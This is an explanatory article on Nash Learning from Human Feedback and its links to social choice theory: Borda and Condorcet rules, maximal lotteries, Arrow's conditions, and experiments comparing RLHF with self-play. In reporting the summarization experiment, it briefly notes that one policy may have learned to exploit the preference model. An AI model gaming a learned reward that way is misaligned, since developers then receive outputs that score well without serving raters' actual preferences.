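# Rémi Munos's Nash Learning from Human Feedback in social choice theory and pluralistic alignment

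## Voting rules and training on human comparisons before 2023

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in December 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of adjusting a chatbot to such judgements. NLHF trains the model towards the equilibrium of a game. In the method's simplest form, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. The rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn conflicting preferences into a common decision. The connection interests people who work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect the range of values in a population. RLHF also implicitly uses a voting rule, which is much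 older than the maximal lottery.

### From comparisons to a reward score

In RLHF, people called raters look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons, a function r that gives each response a single number. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this scheme in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), with short clips of behaviour in place of written responses. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices:

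P(y over y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

P(y over y') is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y'. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when y's reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons.

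A second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high-reward responses, while a KL penalty with weight τ discourages large departures from the starting model (the reference policy). If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimal probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(y)/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When τ is small, a slight advantage in reward becomes a large advantage in probability. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that this step can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

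### What happens when raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a single score and has no term that varies between raters. If two raters give opposite answers, the model can only represent their disagreement as noise around a shared judgement.

Some of the disagreement among labelers is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. Taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if individual labelers make partly random mistakes. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. On harder, four-way choices, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that they agreed with their labelers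 on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries, against 25% by chance. But neither an agreement rate nor a Bradley–Terry fit can separate mistakes from differences of taste or interest.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. The comparisons then favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20, and the fitted reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A population of identical students who each pick that response 80% of the time would produce the same data. In the first population, though, training spares the majority a small inconvenience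 by removing information that a minority badly needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. When raters differ in this way, fitting a reward amounts to counting their votes under some voting rule.

### Borda, Condorcet and five voters

This literature still uses the standards of two 18th-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Each point corresponds to one pairwise comparison won, so pairwise data is enough to compute the Borda count. Condorcet's standard is majority rule, and a Condorcet winner is an option that wins a majority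 against every other option in pairwise votes.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can differ, with an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. But a majority rank blue first, so blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

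Green causes the gap. Nobody ranks it first and all five voters put it below red, but red gets five points from being ranked above green, while blue gets only three. Without green, blue wins 3–2, although no voter has changed their mind about red and blue. The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If the three blue supporters falsely put red last, the totals become blue 6, green 5, red 4, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this criticism to raters in RLHF.

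Red is still a defensible choice, since no voter ranks it last, whereas two rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptance over deep support. Its critics reply that it tends to reward bland options.

Majority rule does not always produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. A reward score cannot represent this cycle, because it would need r(red) > r(blue) > r(green) > r(red). The Borda count gives each colour 3 points.

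### Why a Bradley–Terry reward ranks by Borda score

RLHF provably applies the Borda rule if developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards then rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Let D be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison, and let Borda(y) be the average of P(y over z) when z comes from D. The slope of the expected loss with respect to r(y) is D(y) times the average, over z, of

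σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero, so the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z equals Borda(y). If f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, then Borda(y) = f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This argument assumes the loss has a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large rewards. The slope of that penalty also rises with the reward, so the rewards still rank responses by Borda score.

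So the fit gets each response's average win rate right, and may get individual pairs wrong. For the five voters, with all pairs equally common in the data, the fitted rewards put red about 0.31 above blue and green about 1.24 below it:

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

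Red's two win rates add up to 140% in both columns, but the model predicts that a majority prefers red to blue, when the majority actually prefers blue. Optimisation then enlarges this mistake. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the colours equal probability, the trained policy would answer red about 21 times as often as blue.

The result is far older than language models. Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, 24 years before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently. He begins his paper, translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), by noting that counting wins ranks players well when everyone plays everyone equally often, but fails when a tournament breaks off early. Zermelo wanted a method for the second case, but he also proved that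 in the first case his fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their win totals, as the statistician Mark Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*. Lester Ford derived this again in 1957. According to Halpern and colleagues, the early versions all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues published the form closest to the present theorem in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF, with disagreement among raters as one of the things the reward averages over.

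They also checked it in a small simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while one at 0.8 or above was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing. Expected utility therefore rose across the whole range, but the Borda score fell sharply at 0.8 because the upper options lost half their comparisons with the lower ones. Ordinary preference learning produced rewards that closely followed the Borda score.

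It is less certain how far the theorem describes a production system. The theorem's result depends on which responses developers choose to compare. In the colour example, red outscores blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the comparison candidates. The result also depends on the logistic curve. Glickman cites a 1963 proof by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that, among linear paired-comparison models, only Zermelo's ranks players by their win totals. Many developers also collect several labels per comparison and keep only the majority answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Blue would come first under that rule.

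The least realistic assumption is that every response can receive any score. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and colleagues for rewards that are linear in fixed features of a response. Even when every rater prefers one response to another, the fitted reward can rank the preferred response lower, which the Borda count never does. The claim that "RLHF is Borda" therefore describes an ideal case, though it is a good guide to what the training objective favours.

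### Maximal lotteries

No voting method can always pick a Condorcet winner, because cycles sometimes leave none to pick. In 1965, Germain Kreweras suggested getting around this by letting the rule choose a probability distribution over the options. Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984 under the name maximal lottery.

A maximal lottery is defined using majority margins. The margin M(y, y') is the share of voters who prefer y to y' minus the share who prefer y' to y, so blue's margin over red in the colour example is 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. In the corresponding game, two players each name an option at the same time, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's option over the second's (a negative margin reverses the payment). The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because M(y, y') = −M(y', y). A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy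 for this game, meaning a distribution p whose expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. When there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is to name it every time, so the maximal lottery for the five voters always picks blue.

*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* defines an option's Borda score as the sum of its majority margins over all the others, which gives the same ranking as the usual points. A Borda winner is therefore a best reply to an opponent who names options uniformly at random, while a maximal lottery at least breaks even against any opponent.

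With three options in a cycle the lottery has a simple formula. Say a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three options need positive probability, because a mixture of only two would lose to one of them or to the third. With all three in play, the expected margin against each option must be exactly zero:

- against a: p(c)·M(c, a) = p(b)·M(a, b)
- against b: p(a)·M(a, b) = p(c)·M(b, c)
- against c: p(b)·M(b, c) = p(a)·M(c, a)

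The solution is p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b, c) : M(c, a) : M(a, b). Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, gives an example in which *a* beats *b* by 1, *b* beats *c* by 1/3 and *c* beats *a* by 2/3. Each alternative's share is the margin between the other two divided by the sum of the margins, which is 2. So *a* gets (1/3)/2 = 1/6, *b* gets (2/3)/2 = 1/3 and *c* gets 1/2. Although *a* has the largest win, it gets the smallest share because that win makes *a* tempting to an opponent, and the lottery must put enough weight on *c* to counter an opponent who chooses *a*.

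Voters with consistent rankings could not produce those margins. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three margins can never sum to more than 1. Brandt's slides for *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2022) give an example with twelve voters who have consistent rankings: four rank a, b, c; three rank b, c, a; and five rank c, a, b. The margins are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, half of the earlier ones, and the lottery is again 1/6, 1/3, 1/2. Under the Borda count, a and c tie on 13 points and b comes last with 10, yet the lottery gives b twice the probability of a. The lottery also doesn't match the voters' first choices, since a third of them rank a first but a gets a sixth of the probability.

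For an odd number of voters with strict rankings, the maximal lottery is unique, and linear programming can find it quickly. Felix Brandt and Florian Brandl showed that it can also emerge without anyone computing it. In their process, an urn holds balls labelled with the names of options. A random voter draws two balls, relabels the one they like less to match the other, and puts both back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random new label. With enough balls and rare enough random changes, the mix in the urn stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time, regardless of the starting mix. Voters only compare two options at a time, as raters do in RLHF.

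## The 2023 proposal and why its equilibrium is a maximal lottery

NLHF uses the same data as RLHF, people's choices between two responses, but doesn't assume that one score per response can explain them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024, the conference version of their December 2023 paper) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and y', and estimates P(y over y'). Developers can make one by prompting an ordinary language model to pick the better of two responses, converting its output into a number between 0 and 1, and fine-tuning the model on the raters' choices. These numbers don't have to fit a single ranking, so a preference model can represent a Condorcet cycle.

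A preference model also depends less than a reward model does on which responses developers choose to compare. In the five-voter example, red's reward exceeded blue's only because green appeared often enough among the responses compared. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, P(blue over red) stays at 60% however often green appears. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the estimate is more accurate for some pairs than for others.

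### A game with value one half

Write P(π over π') for the average of P(y over y') when y comes from policy π and y' from policy π'. NLHF looks for the policy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π', of P(π over π')

This is a two-player game in which the first player chooses a policy π and the second chooses a policy π'. The first player receives P(π over π') and the second receives 1 − P(π over π'). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

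The highest win rate a player can guarantee is 1/2. No policy can guarantee more, because the rival can copy it, and a policy ties with itself. A player who commits second can secure 1/2 by copying. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first, so a player who commits first can guarantee 1/2 too. The policy π* therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Both players can use it, so developers need to train only one model.

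### From win rates to majority margins

The majority margin M(y, y') is P(y over y') minus P(y' over y). These two probabilities add up to one if a tie counts as half a vote for each side, so

P(y over y') = 1/2 + M(y, y')/2

The same relation holds after averaging over any two policies. The NLHF game is therefore the margin game of Kreweras and Fishburn with every payoff halved and then increased by 1/2, which doesn't change the solutions. A policy that wins at least half the time against every rival has an expected margin of at least zero against each of them, so it is a maximal lottery.

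For the five voters, NLHF would always answer blue. For the twelve voters, the margins of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 correspond to probabilities of 3/4, 7/12 and 2/3 in the preference model. The trained policy would choose a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the same as the maximal lottery.

The equivalence holds under three conditions. First, the policy must be able to choose a separate distribution over responses for each prompt. NLHF averages over prompts, but such a policy solves each prompt's game separately, as if every prompt had its own election. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. Second, the set of possible responses must be finite, which a length limit ensures. If there were no limit and raters always preferred the longer response, every policy would lose to one that gives longer responses, and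 no equilibrium would exist. Third, the game must have no KL penalty, although practical versions of NLHF have one.

Since each P(y over y') is an average over raters, the preference model does not record who preferred what. Suppose half the raters rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50, and b is everyone's second choice. Now suppose half rank b, c, a and half rank a, c, b. Every pair still splits 50–50, so NLHF receives the same numbers, even though b is now the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other.

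Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make this objection to the whole family of methods. They argue that averaging makes a response that some people strongly like and others strongly dislike look the same as one that most people find acceptable. They replace the average in the game with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Their main version applies this measure to the rival's choice of response, though the framework also allows for risk across annotators.

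### The argument from diversity

Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF can suit a divided population better than RLHF. They first show, with an example like that of Ana, Bob and Carla, that three raters who each rank the responses consistently can still produce a cycle of two-to-one majorities. The equilibrium for this cycle gives each response a probability of one third.

Their main example has three types of rater, who make up 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population. Each type cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent between the others. The margin on each pair is then the share of raters who care about it, and the three-option formula gives y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε. With ε = 0.03:

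| Rater type | Share of raters | Preference | Equilibrium probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3% | y2 over y1 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 34.8% | y1 over y3 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 34.8% | y3 over y2 | 30.3% |

RLHF fits a slightly higher reward to y1, which wins 51.1% of comparisons on average against the other two responses, while y3 wins 50% and y2 wins 48.9%. A policy that only maximises reward therefore always answers y1. If ε changes to −0.03, y2 has the highest reward and RLHF switches to it completely, whereas the equilibrium only moves to 31.8%, 31.8% and 36.3%. Munos and colleagues conclude that the NLHF solution reflects the diversity of preferences more closely and is less sensitive to small changes in the population.

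The example doesn't establish this in general. The equilibrium changes smoothly here because the majorities form a cycle on both sides of ε = 0. With two responses and no KL penalty, NLHF puts all probability on the response the majority prefers, so it switches completely when support crosses 50%. The RLHF policy jumps only because it has no KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, it would choose y1 about 44% of the time, y3 32% and y2 24%, and these shares would also change smoothly with ε.

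The equilibrium probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups either. The smallest group's preferred response gets 34.8%, more than that group's share, while the preferred response of type 3, a larger group, gets only 30.3%. A response's probability depends on the margin between its two competitors, so the size of a group can raise the probability of a response the group has no opinion about.

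### What the KL penalty changes

In the practical version of NLHF, each player pays τ times the KL divergence of their policy from the reference policy. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the unpenalised game can have many. Horwitz and colleagues express the equilibrium in a form equivalent to

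π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y over π)/τ)

Each response starts with its reference probability and gains according to its win rate against the equilibrium policy itself.

In an example with two responses, raters split 60/40 and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. If the trained policy gives the majority response probability p, the majority response has a win rate of 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p) and the minority response has 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is 0.1 for every p, so the odds in favour of the majority response are exp(0.1/τ). Its probability is 73% at τ = 0.1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.01. Without a penalty it would be 100%.

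The minority's 27% at τ = 0.1 thus comes from the penalty, not the voting rule, and doesn't reliably reflect the size of the minority. At τ = 0.247 the policy would happen to reproduce the 60/40 split, but the same setting turns a 90/10 split into about 84/16. The penalty can also keep the policy close to the reference policy when most raters prefer a different response. If the reference policy gives the majority response a probability of 10%, training at τ = 0.1 raises it to only 23%.

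The same τ constrains RLHF less. For a 60/40 split, the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, while the gap in win rates is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, RLHF would therefore give the majority response a probability of 98%.

A constraint on the policy can make the two methods choose different policies even when a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. In an example from the NLHF paper, y1, y2 and y3 have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the policy has to give y1 twice the probability of y2. A strong KL penalty can have roughly this effect. The highest average reward, 0.73, comes from answering y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third. Always answering y3 has an average reward of 0.69, but y3 beats that mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons, so NLHF chooses y3.

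### Nash-MD and the summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compute the penalised equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard method for optimising probability distributions. Each step, with step size α, has two parts:

- Form a rival m by mixing the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ατ) · π_ref(y)^(ατ).
- Raise the probability of responses that beat this rival: new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(α · P(y over m)).

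With suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas with many older algorithms only the average of the policies converges, which would require developers to store a long series of language models. But the bound grows without limit as τ approaches zero and the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery. It also assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation that samples one response from the current policy and one from a mixture, then rewards the first according to the preference model.

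Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. The preference model agreed with human choices on about 78% of test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained policies for 10,000 steps and asked a larger language model, PaLM 2, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The best version of Nash-MD, with a mixing weight of 0.125 on the reference policy, beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. Pure self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8%, perhaps because it learned to exploit the preference model.

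The experiment was an early demonstration that the method could run on a language model. The judges were PaLM 2 and, in a second set of comparisons, the preference model from training. Neither distinguished between individual raters, so the results couldn't show how well the policies served raters who disagree with each other. The theoretical bound gives little information about how close the policies came to the equilibrium, since it is still 12.5 after 10,000 steps at the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used. They state that they did not aim to show that either method was better, and note that the comparison also depends on the quality of the two learned models.

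### How researchers found the connection

Munos had worked with the concepts of Condorcet and Borda a decade earlier, in research on dueling bandits. In this problem, a learner has to find the best of several actions but sees only which of two actions wins a comparison. A typical application is choosing between ways of ranking search results. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, including Munos, explained that they sought the Condorcet winner rather than the Borda winner because users prefer the Condorcet winner when the two are compared directly. Their method assumed that a Condorcet winner exists.

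Masrour Zoghi, the first author of that paper, also co-wrote *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which removed the assumption. It allowed the learner to choose at random and defined a von Neumann winner as a distribution that beats or ties every action. It counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so its payoffs were majority margins, and converted them to win probabilities with the same formula as above.

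Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, introduced the von Neumann winner to the theory of RLHF shortly before the NLHF paper appeared. They defined it by the same max-min objective and noted that social choice theorists had studied it as maximal lotteries, citing Kreweras and Fishburn. Munos and colleagues cite Wang's team for its work on Nash equilibria, but they cite no social choice literature. They cite Martin Gardner's 1970 article about nontransitive dice on cyclic preferences. In an appendix, they prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward reproduces each response's average win rate. This is the key step in the Borda equivalence, though they don't mention Borda.

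A month after the NLHF paper, Swamy, Dann and colleagues explicitly presented the same equilibrium as an idea from social choice in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They called it the minimax winner and used the majority margin, 2P − 1, as the payoff. They compare reward-based RLHF to finding a Copeland winner, but their formula adds up margins, which yields the Borda winner instead. The two coincide in their example because every margin there is −1, 0 or 1.

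Unlike the summarization experiment, one simulation by Swamy and colleagues included disagreement. Each of three groups had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. Across a range of group sizes, the self-play algorithm came very close to the minimax winner, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option.

Later papers continued to use different names for the solution. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applied the same objective to language models and called the solution a von Neumann winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues called it a maximal lottery in 2025 and made the connection their main subject. By 2026, Hollender and Kraiczy treated the equivalence as background in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explaining it in a footnote by the change of units between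 the two games. They credit Wang's and Maura-Rivero's teams with explicitly referring to maximal lotteries.

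## What the 2025 results say about majorities, duplicates and average welfare

In January 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommended maximal lotteries as a target for training language models, with NLHF as a practical way to reach them. They argued that NLHF would inherit several properties that theorists had already proved for the voting rule:

- Majority and Condorcet consistency: the policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, which includes any response that most raters rank first.
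- Clone consistency: adding a copy of a response doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in a probabilistic sense.
- Participation: no rater can get a better outcome by staying away.
- Reinforcement: if two groups of raters separately produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too.

An open-ended prompt has so many possible responses that perhaps none beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer this objection with the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it by majority. For example, there might be many good summaries of the French Revolution. Raters could disagree about which is best, while a majority still preferred any of them to any summary outside the set.

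### Arrow's conditions with lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe the maximal lottery as the only probabilistic rule that meets Kenneth Arrow's conditions. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions at once. If everyone prefers a to b, the group must too (Pareto optimality). The group's preference between a and b must depend only on how individuals compare the two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No single voter may dictate the result.

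Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, found a way around this theorem under the following conditions:

- The group compares probability distributions (lotteries) over a finite set of options, not just the options themselves.
- Preferences between lotteries are continuous, so tiny changes in the probabilities don't reverse them. They are also convex: someone who prefers p to q also prefers any mixture of the two to q. A third condition, symmetry, concerns the strength of preferences. Preferences need not be transitive, either for individuals or for the group.
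- Voters may rank the options in any order. Each voter prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when a draw from p is more likely to beat a draw from q than to lose to it.
- The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and independence, both applied to lotteries, and treats all voters alike.

Only one rule then remains, which compares two lotteries by their expected majority margin. A maximal lottery is a top choice under that rule.

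Brandl and Brandt prove that if voters may rank the options in any order, this condition on how they compare lotteries is the only way of extending their rankings to lotteries that permits such a rule. But the condition is strong, because a voter who ranks A above B and B above C must prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to a certain B, however bad C is. Many raters would prefer B if C were dangerous medical advice. For voters who maximise expected utility instead, Brandl and Brandt show that Arrow's conditions can be met only if each voter divides the options into two classes, and the rule is then approval voting.

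The independence condition is also weaker than its name suggests. In an example by Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose between four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses to A and C by 80 votes each, but beats B by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D nothing, and withdrawing D doesn't change it. But if C withdrew, A would beat both remaining budgets and get 100%, even though no delegate had changed their mind about A and B. Independence applies to the group's preferences between lotteries, and doesn't keep the ratio of two options' probabilities fixed.

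### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their argument on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. They trained one copy of the pretrained model as a reward model. They trained a second copy as a policy against that reward model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a third as a policy using SPO, the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues. They used no KL penalty for either policy.

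The prompt asked the model for its favourite colour. The researchers used the five voters and the three-voter cycle described earlier. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated voter, then recording that voter's choice.

| Population | RLHF policy | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Red, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
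| Same voters, red and blue only | Blue, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
| Ana, Bob and Carla (cycle) | Green, 100% | About 33% each |

RLHF's choice of green in the cycle was arbitrary, since the three colours have almost the same Borda score. The other results also match the theory, including RLHF's switch from blue to red when green becomes available.

The comparison was easier for self-play than a realistic one would be. RLHF had to learn a reward model, but the self-play policy received the vote shares directly from the dataset and so avoided the errors of a learned preference model. The researchers also made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the colour words to keep self-play exploring. Removing green could not have changed the result, because green has zero probability in the five-voter lottery. A test that removed one colour from the cycle would have changed the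 probabilities of the other two.

### How often a Condorcet winner is missing

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that without ties or a KL penalty, the NLHF policy always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. One direction follows from the known fact that a maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner. Conversely, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, so if it always gives the same response, that response must beat each of the others.

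When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy gives positive probability to at least three responses. Liu and colleagues proved that these responses all belong to the Smith set, but the policy may give zero probability to some members of the set. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them probability 1/3 each and the fourth zero. A cycle doesn't always lead to a mixed policy, because a Condorcet winner can beat all the responses in the cycle.

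To estimate how often a winner is missing, Liu and colleagues assume that each rater independently builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. All the weights lie between two positive bounds. With m raters (at least three) and a growing number n of responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up

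With three raters, the probability of a winner falls as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. With any even number of raters, it falls as 1/n. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. With only three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle, according to their simulation.

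These figures are limited evidence about divided populations. The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers a response with weight w to one with weight w' with probability w/(w + w'). As more raters vote on a fixed number of responses, the response with the largest weight becomes the Condorcet winner. The theorem finds no such winner because a few raters face a huge number of similarly good responses, not because the population has conflicting values. The bounds on the weights also rule out responses that almost everyone rejects. If weights run from 1 to 10, a rater still prefers the worst response to the best with probability 1/11.

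There is little direct evidence from raters about how often majority preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study as evidence that cycles exist in real data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also cites earlier observations of intransitive human preferences, but gives no frequency. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but its "voters" were metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, that ranked language models. It also searched every set of three metrics and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle. Its results therefore can't show how often majority preferences among people are cyclic for chatbot responses. Ordinary rating data is poorly suited to measuring this because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it covers only a sparse set of comparisons. Finding a majority cycle requires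 several raters' judgements on each pair among three responses to the same prompt.

### When the preference model is wrong

NLHF has to work with estimates of P(y over y'). *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the payoff is some function Ψ of the true probability. Ψ can represent a deliberate change to the game or an error in the preference model.

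The game still selects every Condorcet winner if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) whenever t ≥ 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2.

The model can thus misjudge the size of a majority as long as it gets the winner of each pair right. Staying inside the Smith set requires more. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the exact condition is that Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, as before, and that

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t

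A win must add as much to the payoff as the corresponding loss subtracts. The log-odds function log(t/(1 − t)) meets this condition. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards, so the game reduces to RLHF.

The extra condition requires a learned preference model's estimates of P(y over y') and P(y' over y) to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use, including the one in the original NLHF paper, don't guarantee this.

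For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 90 to 10, and d loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The correct lottery chooses a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. Suppose the preference model outputs 0% instead of 10% but is otherwise correct. Against a policy that mixes a, b and c equally, each of those three then has an average payoff of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.47. Response d has a payoff of 0.49, and the policy with the best worst case always answers d, even though d is the only response that loses to all the others. Developers can make the two probabilities for each pair sum to 1 again by querying the model in both orders and averaging P(y over y') with 1 − P(y' over y).

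### Copies and near-copies

Language models often phrase the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions among the candidates depends on sampling as much as on human preferences. This number can change RLHF's result. In the five-voter example, including four copies of blue makes green a small enough share of the candidates that blue's reward overtakes red's. NLHF chooses blue with or without the extra copies, and when they are included, the copies of blue split the 100% probability among them.

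Exact copies never disturb a maximal lottery in this way, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however close they are to the original. If 51% of raters prefer a reworded version of the Condorcet winner to the original, and the new version also beats everything else, it takes all of the original's probability. That is harmless if the wording doesn't matter. A more serious case is one where blue beats red by 50.1% to 49.9%, and a slight rewording of red beats both by the same margin. The policy then switches from blue to the new red, so a trivial edit changes the substance of the answer.

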